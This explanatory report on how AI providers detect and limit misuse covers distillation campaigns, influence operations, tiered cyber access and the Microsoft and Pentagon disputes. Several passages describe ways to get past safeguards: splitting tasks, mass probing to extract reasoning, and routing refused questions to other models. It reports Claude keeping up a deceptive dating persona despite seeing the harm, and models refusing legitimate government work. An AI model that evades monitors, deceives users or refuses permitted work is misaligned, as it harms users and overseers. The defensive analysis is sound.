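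Anthropic found different evidence against each company. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, which made the campaign harder to recognise, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests, and compared the timing of those requests with the company's public product plans.

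Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could see how MiniMax responded to events. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic made these accusations against its competitors, and it also argues that the copying strengthens the case for export controls on chips. It did not publish account records that outsiders could check, though it said that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

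Anthropic responded by adding classifiers, tightening checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and sharing more technical evidence with other developers and cloud companies. In September 2026 it reported further copying campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the original three, and gave figures for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
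|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |

Alibaba accounted for about nine times as many exchanges as all three companies in the February report combined. At its peak, it used more than 3,500 accounts for nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so its average account made more exchanges in a day than the average account in the earlier report made in total. The figures do not show how much of the increase came from more copying and how much from better detection.

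The September report also shows how hard it can be to establish who is behind a request. Some accounts in Alibaba's network carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' questions to Claude and returning its answers as their own. Someone who thought they were using a Chinese model could therefore have sent private documents to an American company, whose investigators might later read them.

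### How developers find other cases

OpenAI disrupted and publicly reported more than 40 networks of accounts between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It published more cases in 2026, including two groups of accounts, probably from China (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026), and a Russian group that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

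People who run influence campaigns often reveal their operations by using the model for office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes one group that used ChatGPT to write social media posts and code that automated logins, and to polish work reports about how the group operated.

In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a larger Russian campaign that had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, thought that using ChatGPT as a shortcut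 for these reports had helped OpenAI catch them.

The reports were not entirely reliable, since the operators had an interest in impressing their superiors. They asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had not been involved, and OpenAI could not confirm all of their claims. But OpenAI concluded that the campaign had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly, which it had not seen before in such a case.

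Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from dating scams to missile software. The table lists some cases from both companies and what each company disclosed about how it recognised them.

| Case | Company | Scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily | Anthropic | A reseller platform with dozens of researchers as users | A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and staff investigated further |
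| Grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox | Anthropic | A reseller with more than a dozen customers and tens of thousands of messages | The reseller logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Anthropic | Three development programmes and one apparently failed rocket test | An internal investigation into suspected weapons development |
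| Russian influence campaign in Latin America | OpenAI | Number of accounts not disclosed | The operators' own work reports |
| Iranian influence campaign | OpenAI | Nearly 100 published articles under seven invented names | Drafts and emails to editors in ChatGPT; at least one invented journalist's social media showed a location in Iran |

Both companies choose which cases to publish and supply their own figures. Anthropic says it selects the most notable cases, not typical ones. Threat reports also omit undetected abuse, so a rise in reported cases could reflect more abuse or better detection.

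The published cases probably overrepresent careless people. Anthropic makes this point about biology, where it regards an openly stated wish to cause harm as a sign of an unsophisticated user. A skilled one would give each request a plausible scientific reason. Anthropic found more of this work by starting from the users instead of the requests. In 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it identified about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served military purposes.

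Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* reports, from a newspaper's account of Anthropic's stock-market filing, that customers who broke its access rules may have supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue from January to September 2026, or between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion. Anthropic explained that these customers continue to pay until it finds and blocks them, which takes time, so the figure gives a rough idea of how much rule-breaking continues before a provider stops it. It does not measure harmful use, because the customers broke the rules by reselling Claude without permission or using it in countries that Anthropic does not serve.

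### When every request looks harmless

Investigators could read the purpose of the influence campaigns in the operators' own words, but customers can carry out other projects without ever mentioning the purpose. One Russian customer used Claude to obtain equipment with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence industry. The requests, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane", were for help with looking up suppliers, asking for prices and drafting tender documents. However, the customer's briefings to a superior openly described the arrangements as a way around European trade controls.

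A fraudulent business can be even harder to detect, because the evidence may lie outside its exchanges with the model. Anthropic found a group of dating apps where about three-quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. Customers had to keep paying to exchange messages with them, and the operators told Claude never to admit that the characters were automated. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

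The operators' standing instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app. Reading a whole conversation would not have shown an investigator that customers were paying for it or believed they were talking to a person. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm to the customer in its reasoning but continued to play the character. To understand the business, investigators needed to know about the apps, the payments and the people the operators hired to make video calls.

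In biology, an investigator may know exactly what a researcher is doing and still be unsure why. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them. The stated aim was to find painkillers, but the catalogue also covered molecules that cause paralysis. Anthropic designed its classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons, so it let most of the work through, as intended.

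Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm, and that only vetted users should have access to advanced biological abilities. Even interviewing the researcher might not establish the purpose of the work. Many scientists in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme believed their work was defensive or basic research.

Researchers have tested monitors that judge a series of requests together. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Chen, Joshi and colleagues divided harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts. This method succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 87 per cent of the time on average. A monitor that judged each new request together with the earlier ones defended successfully in 93 per cent of cases, and mixing in unrelated requests did not defeat it. In *Benchmarking Misuse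 Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), Brown and colleagues also found that dividing a task helped attackers and that defences that remember earlier requests were promising.

These results support looking at whole sequences, but Chen and colleagues tested their monitor under much easier conditions than a commercial provider faces. The monitor received all the parts of a task in order, whereas a provider may receive them weeks apart, from several accounts, among billions of other requests. The weapons developers in Yemen divided their work between sessions so that no single session revealed its full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests.

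Some customers also test which requests get past a provider's safeguards. Anthropic reports that one AI company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to try to extract Claude's private reasoning. The great majority failed, but the company used the methods that worked in a much larger campaign. A monitor that assessed each request separately would have recorded a high rate of blocked attempts, but it might have detected the testing if it had assessed the requests together.

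### Requests the developer cannot review

Analysing a series of requests requires storing them. Hospitals, banks and other customers with confidential data often negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after it has responded. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators cannot read earlier conversations.

The people behind the chikungunya research reached Claude through a platform that hid its location by routing requests through the United States, and they used a zero-retention service to conceal the content of those requests. Anthropic learned about the platform partly because the platform's developers also used ordinary accounts, where investigators could read their conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts it found in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and researchers continued to reach Claude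 through partners with zero-retention agreements.

Anthropic has since begun offering a partial remedy. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards became available for public testing in November 2026. The tool helps zero-retention customers find misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This should suit a bank worried about a dishonest employee, but it seems less useful if the customer is the abuser, since the evidence stays with the customer.

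When a model runs on another company's cloud, that company handles the requests, so the developer also depends on it for records. Google Cloud requires log sharing for Anthropic's most advanced models, which lets both companies examine the logs. Without such an agreement, each may see only part of a campaign. The networks that copied Claude, for example, spread their accounts across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds. Anthropic now sends cloud companies technical evidence to help them recognise the same networks.

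Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, leave the largest gap in monitoring. If a customer runs one on rented chips, the customer may monitor its own users, but neither the model's developer nor the owner of the chips normally sees the requests, so neither can monitor how the customer uses the model.

| Arrangement | Who can read the requests | Who monitors them |
|---|---|---|
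| Developer's own service, ordinary terms | The developer | The developer |
| Developer's own service, zero retention | The developer's systems, but only while they answer | The developer's classifiers, one exchange at a time; the customer, if it has suitable tools |
| Developer's model on another company's cloud | The cloud company; the developer, if the contract lets it | The cloud company, the developer or both, depending on the contract |
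| Open-weight model on rented chips | The customer that runs it | The customer, if it chooses to |

Customers can move between these arrangements, often within the same project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers may use different models at different stages of their work. A Chinese researcher described in Anthropic's report used Claude to build software for choosing military targets and connected it to another model on a private network. Anthropic could ban the researcher from Claude but not from the other model.

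This is substitution again, except that the customer moves individual requests instead of chips. After the bans, the developer of the platform behind the chikungunya research automated this with software that sent biology questions to more permissive models. Before releasing an update, the developer tested it with questions that Claude would normally refuse, and the update failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the system's code because the developer had described it as a way to deal with a model that refused too often.

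## Supplying compute in forms that limit its use

A provider that cannot tell what a customer will do with a general resource can supply a narrower one instead. Some lenders do this when they pay a borrower's supplier directly. A compute provider can do it by offering managed training, a hosted model or a finished product in place of raw chips. Each narrower form prevents some acceptable uses along with some forbidden ones.

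### From chips to finished work

| Form of supply | What the customer can no longer do | What the provider can see | What legitimate customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Nothing the hardware allows | Chip-hours and hardware readings | Nothing |
| Managed training without customer code | Run other programs, such as cryptocurrency miners or attack tools | The dataset and settings as well | Their own model designs and training methods; secrecy of their data |
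| Hosted model | Train a model on the provider's machines, or remove the model's safeguards | Prompts and answers | Offline use, control over the version they run, certainty of supply |
| Finished product, such as a code scanner | Give the model their own instructions | Whatever material they submit | Any use the designer did not plan for |

Managed training restricts the training far more than it restricts use of the finished model. A customer allowed to download the model can run it anywhere, where the provider can't monitor it. The provider can continue monitoring if it keeps the model and only answers requests. Some honest customers cannot use managed training at all. The weather firm in the earlier example would have no use for a service that only fine-tunes language models.

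Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to keep it running. On 12 June 2026, within days of launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both because the US government ordered it to under export control law. Customers could have kept using a model they had downloaded.

Claude Security, the narrowest form in the table, can reach customers whom nobody has vetted for the underlying model. It scans code for weaknesses and suggests repairs. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through this product even if they have not joined the company's programme for security professionals. An intruder who had stolen a company's code might still use the product to find weaknesses in it, but could not ask the model to write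 the attack.

Supplying compute in a narrower form also weakens substitution, because it can replace less of the buyer's other work, but does not end it. In the earlier example, a firm with 1,000 chips rented 400 more, moved permitted work to them, and raised its forbidden work from 200 chips to 600. Suppose the firm instead buys a hosted chatbot that can replace only a customer-service system running on 150 of its own chips. Moving those chips to forbidden work raises the total to 350.

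### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic has further limited how a hosted model can be used by releasing it in two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the first pair, which shared one underlying model. Fable was for the general public, while Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, initially went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the answer came instead from Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model without the abilities that worried Anthropic. The user was told of the switch.

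The switch to the weaker model happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but it affected a few professions far more than others because Anthropic had routed most biology and chemistry requests to that model. If biologists accounted for 2 per cent of sessions and all of theirs triggered the switch, the overall rate could still be 5 per cent, with everyone else affected in about 3 per cent of their sessions.

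Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable could now look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) and for finding flaws in compiled programs still went to an Opus model. Anthropic expected its cyber safeguards to intervene about 60 per cent less often in an average session of its programming tool. Part of that reduction came from permitting more, so it does not measure how much better the classifiers had become at telling attackers from defenders.

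The biology safeguards intervened 85 per cent less often on harmless elementary and medical questions than at Fable 5's launch. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to the weaker model. The safeguards also annoyed some developers. In Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

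The next pair appeared in November. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1, and it says the safeguards are equally robust.

Anthropic's evidence for that robustness comes mostly from tests it arranged. In a bug bounty before Fable 5's release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards. They found none, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. This strategy requires a hosted model because it relies on monitoring the attempts.

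### Who gets the permissive version

OpenAI also gives vetted customers more access than the public. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary access, Blue and Red, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three.

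| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Identity checks; organisations may have to describe their security work | Fewer refusals for malware analysis, incident response and testing repairs, on some models |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Penetration testing and exploit development; specialised cyber models |
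| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business checks; a description of the work; a statement of security controls | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof that the team or firm does authorised offensive testing | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Proof of authority to test critical systems, and an account of what the Red Team tier does not allow; review with the US government | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

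The evidence requirements become stricter as the permitted work gets closer to an attack. A company's own testing team that wants Red Team Access must document the company's security programme, for example with a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and supply professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report.

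A firm that tests other companies' systems can qualify with one recognised credential, such as a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or redacted document. Anthropic says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

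This is better evidence of purpose than the declarations cloud customers sign, because third parties issued much of it. But it shows what the applicant does for a living, not the purpose of a particular request. An approved tester with genuine certificates could still attack a company that never agreed to a test. Nothing on Anthropic's page requires testers to send Anthropic the target's written permission before each job.

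Anthropic also considers where the abilities might end up. The October 2026 version of its page lists the risks that a customer could divert them or that someone could force the customer to grant access. Anthropic also promises more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These criteria cover some customers whose own work would be acceptable but whose clients' work might not be.

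Both programmes try to stop approved customers from passing access on. OpenAI forbids resale and any use of Daybreak in products for outside customers. Anthropic lets a security firm serve clients if it gets separate approval. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's own staff operate the model, and the client receives only a finished report or repaired code, not the raw output. This is close to a bank paying the builder, since the client gets the work without controlling the resource that produced it.

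Approved accounts are also attractive to thieves. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to register at least one physical security key. Anthropic requires organisations in its Defense tier to replace API keys (the codes that let software use an account) at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys from them.

### What stays blocked and who keeps watching

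Approval removes only some safeguards. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. A security firm with access to Mythos is still subject to the ordinary restrictions on biology. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers, and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. OpenAI has a life sciences program for institutions that already have service agreements with it. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the factors OpenAI considers.

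Anthropic normally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data, and people review what its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support that review, so most customers there cannot join. However, organisations already exempt from data retention may use the programme internally without having their data retained. Anthropic plans to replace this arrangement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers will by default do any human review themselves.

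OpenAI's approval does not include zero data retention by default, and its other safeguards continue to apply. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced another specialised model, trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. Only Red customers with additional approval can use it. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

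*Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, an article on the news site it-daily, reports a test of high-risk requests in which the ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent. The version available through Daybreak Blue answered about 2 per cent, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, answered 57.3 per cent. Blue may well help with malware analysis, its intended use, but it gives defenders almost none of the abilities that OpenAI considers most dangerous.

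The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that this puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is strong when a downloadable model is good enough for the attack, but weaker when only the restricted model is good enough, because attackers are then denied that model too.

Vetting also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but demand is currently delaying Red Team decisions. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to certain US organisations. A small foreign hospital under attack may therefore have to rely on the public version.

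### Nvidia's mining limiter

A supplier can also sell hardware with the restriction built in. Nvidia tried this in February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards designed for video games. Its new GeForce RTX 3060 card came with a limiter that detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards, and cut the mining speed by about half without slowing games. Nvidia sold miners a separate line of processors, and in May 2021 it began adding the limiter, by then called Lite Hash Rate, to new versions of other gaming cards.

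The limiter could discourage mining without making it impossible. Suppose a $330 card earned $6 a day from mining and used $1 a day of electricity. It would pay for itself in 66 days. If the limiter halved the income and the electricity cost stayed the same, that would take 165 days, and a miner would have reason to buy something else.

Miners had recovered much of the lost speed by late 2021, and software that restored full speed became publicly available in May 2022. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining, which removed the reason for the limiter. The limiter had slowed miners for over a year, but it seems to have had little effect on supply, since gaming cards stayed scarce and expensive through 2021.

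Nvidia had more difficulty keeping control of cards it had sold than recognising the workload. Owners could experiment on a card for as long as they liked, and Nvidia could neither see their failed attempts nor take the card back. Once one group got around the limit, everyone else could copy its solution. Developers of open-weight models have the same problem, since people who download a model can remove its safeguards and share the result.

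A limit on rented chips is easier to defend because the provider keeps the machines. The provider can measure power and network traffic from outside the customer's software, notice repeated attempts to evade the limit, change the detection method without asking the customer to install anything, and end the rental even after a customer has defeated the limit. These advantages shrink if the customer controls all the software on the machine, and they disappear once chips are exported. A limiter in an H200 in Shanghai would have much the same weakness as the one in a gaming card, except that its owner might have a government's resources.

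The mining limiter also had an unusually easy target, because Ethereum mining was one well-defined calculation that games never needed. Training a model for an army, by contrast, can involve the same calculations as training one for a hospital.

### Chip time for a named project

Public research programmes restrict compute by granting it to a project instead of selling it to a customer. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme, for example, awards time on Frontier and Aurora, two of the country's largest supercomputers. Applicants explain the scientific question, the software they will run and how many hours they need. Outside scientists assess the merit of the research, and specialists check whether the software can use such a large machine efficiently.

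Suppose a team wins 500,000 node-hours on Frontier to simulate turbulence in jet engines. Each node is a computer with four accelerator chips, so the award is worth 2 million chip-hours, nearly half of what the weather firm rented. The scheduling software charges every job to the project's account, and the team reports its progress against its milestones every quarter. If the project runs for several years, the team has to justify its time again each year. Researchers do not pay for the machines as long as they publish their results, so other scientists can eventually see what the time produced.

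These checks are good at finding a project that has stalled or looks nothing like its proposal. They would probably miss a researcher who used 2 per cent of the hours for something else and still delivered the promised paper. Reviewers look for good science more than they look for diversion, and much of their evidence comes from the project team.

Substitution is less of a problem with INCITE because the programme is meant for work too large to run elsewhere, so its grants free almost no capacity on a team's own machines. The programme can select for such work before it grants any time, whereas a commercial provider has no such reason to turn away a customer that could have used its own machines.

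## Investigating breaches, cutting off customers and deterring others

Some customers will break the rules even when a provider limits what it supplies. The provider then has to decide how much evidence it needs before acting, and judge whether cutting a customer off will stop the forbidden work or only move it elsewhere. Microsoft faced both problems in 2025 with an unusually important customer, Israel's Ministry of Defence.

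### Microsoft and Israel's Ministry of Defence

Microsoft began its first review after employees and members of the public raised concerns about press reports that the Israeli military was using its cloud and AI services to target people in Gaza. The company interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence of such harm or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had breached its terms. It added that the review could not cover the ministry's work on other companies' clouds.

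On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, had been storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. Berger (2025) recounts in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that the unit turned to Microsoft because it lacked the capacity to store an entire population's calls. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. If a minute of recorded speech takes up a megabyte, that is enough space for about 190 million hours of calls. Microsoft would have charged the same to store 11,500 terabytes of satellite images, so the bill could not show what the data contained.

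Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after the report, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. The reviewers examined Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation, as its president, Brad Smith, explained to employees (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

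The business records supported parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. Smith acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access" because of the company's privacy commitments to customers.

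Both reviews relied on much the same kind of evidence, so the newspaper's precise allegation probably explains their different outcomes. A large storage bill is of little use as evidence until a witness has explained what the customer is storing.

Some Microsoft employees may already have had some of the missing information. TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* summarises the newspapers' finding that Microsoft employees had worked closely with Israeli military contractors to build a separate, secure area of Azure for the unit. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* reports that a later inquiry examined whether staff in Israel had told headquarters everything they knew. Microsoft has said that its senior leaders did not know the unit was storing intercepted civilian calls.

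Microsoft's sanction kept its own machines from being used for the surveillance, but it probably did not reduce the total amount of surveillance. According to Berger, Israeli military officials told local news outlets that Unit 8200 had expected the sanction, had backed up its data and had lost no operational capability. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but other reports indicated that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported in 2026 that some defence systems had since moved to Amazon and Google.

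Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it said that Covington's factual findings had not changed and that the ministry had been free to submit evidence that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft also promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them, improve oversight of employees with foreign security clearances, review its policies regularly, give staff more guidance and provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns.

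These reforms should help Microsoft learn more from its own employees, but they do not let it see any more of what customers store. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the military's data, so exactly what the unit stored remains unknown. Microsoft could still act because a company can stop selling a service without the proof that a court would require.

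### When the customer rejects the restriction

Israel's ministry does not appear to have publicly challenged Microsoft's right to forbid mass surveillance. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did challenge Anthropic's right to restrict the department's use of Claude. That dispute was about what the contract should allow, so nobody had to investigate a breach.

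US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a special usage policy that let the Department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

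Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that lawmakers had not anticipated how much AI could do with information about Americans when they wrote existing laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Department switch to another supplier.

The Department held that the military, not a contractor, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Emil Michael, a senior Department official, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He believed this would have given Anthropic a role in approving military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Department, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), objecting to the uncertainty created when a supplier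 keeps control over lawful military uses.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower. It relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court.

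| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reasoning | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism and gave it no chance to respond first | The Department reasonably feared that Anthropic would limit what Claude could do |
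| Latest known position | Still in effect at the time of the second ruling | Anthropic's request for a rehearing was pending on 20 November 2026 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, doubted that the government really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin accepted that the Department may choose any supplier, but ruled that it could not punish a company for disagreeing with it.

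According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court, which considered the other law, had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions but held that the risk depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motives. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing some tasks. The Department could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Department considered authorised.

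Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The majority's concern is strongest for future models, since Anthropic trains each new version and outsiders cannot easily see every way it might refuse. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. However, undisputed evidence in the California case showed that the Department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it, and that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered.

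Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade association CCIA also complains of uncertainty for contractors, though it had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On 18 November the government replied that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

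Congress may also stop the Department from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of a July hearing, mentions a draft defence bill that would do this.

For now, the Department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the Department. The appeals ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

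Anthropic had almost no way to enforce the two restrictions. Claude's government version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts, so it might never have known if the Department had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Microsoft could at least see the ministry's storage use and switch off the services.

### From a warning to a lawsuit

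In less serious cases, a provider can start with a warning. This suits a customer who has misunderstood the rules, such as a student who tries to run a cryptocurrency miner on a university account. But a deliberate abuser may use the warning to work out what gave them away. Throttling (slowing a customer's access or capping its use) is better when the harm depends on volume, as with spam or copying a model, but it does little when one answer is enough to cause harm.

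Suspension gives the provider time to investigate and is easy to reverse, although even a day without service could ruin an online shop. After termination, the customer still keeps whatever it has already downloaded. A provider can also limit either sanction to particular services, as Microsoft did.

Providers can report suspected crimes to the authorities, who can search premises, demand bank records and prosecute. In export cases, a report may expose the customer to penalties much more severe than losing an account. But many breaches of an acceptable-use policy are not crimes, and the police may have little interest in a customer who has only resold access to a chatbot.

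A lawsuit can work where banning an account would punish a customer whose API key had been stolen. In a case made public in January 2025, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over stolen access to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft alleged that they had taken API keys from paying customers, built software to get around the service's safeguards, and resold access to others, who used it to make harmful images.

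The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, which disrupted the operation and helped Microsoft gather evidence. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to the criminal authorities.

Few providers could bring such lawsuits often. Microsoft has a department that specialises in these cases, and the company was itself a victim of the theft. Damages would be hard to collect from a defendant in Iran. A lawsuit would also have been poorly suited to the dispute with Israel's ministry, since Microsoft could switch off the services without a court's help and had no evidence from the files.

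### When a ban deters

A sanction can also discourage people the provider never catches. Suppose a user gains G from a forbidden job and keeps that gain even if the provider finds out later. The provider catches the user with probability p, and the user then loses L. On average, breaking the rule is worth G − pL, so a user who cares only about money will obey when

pL > G

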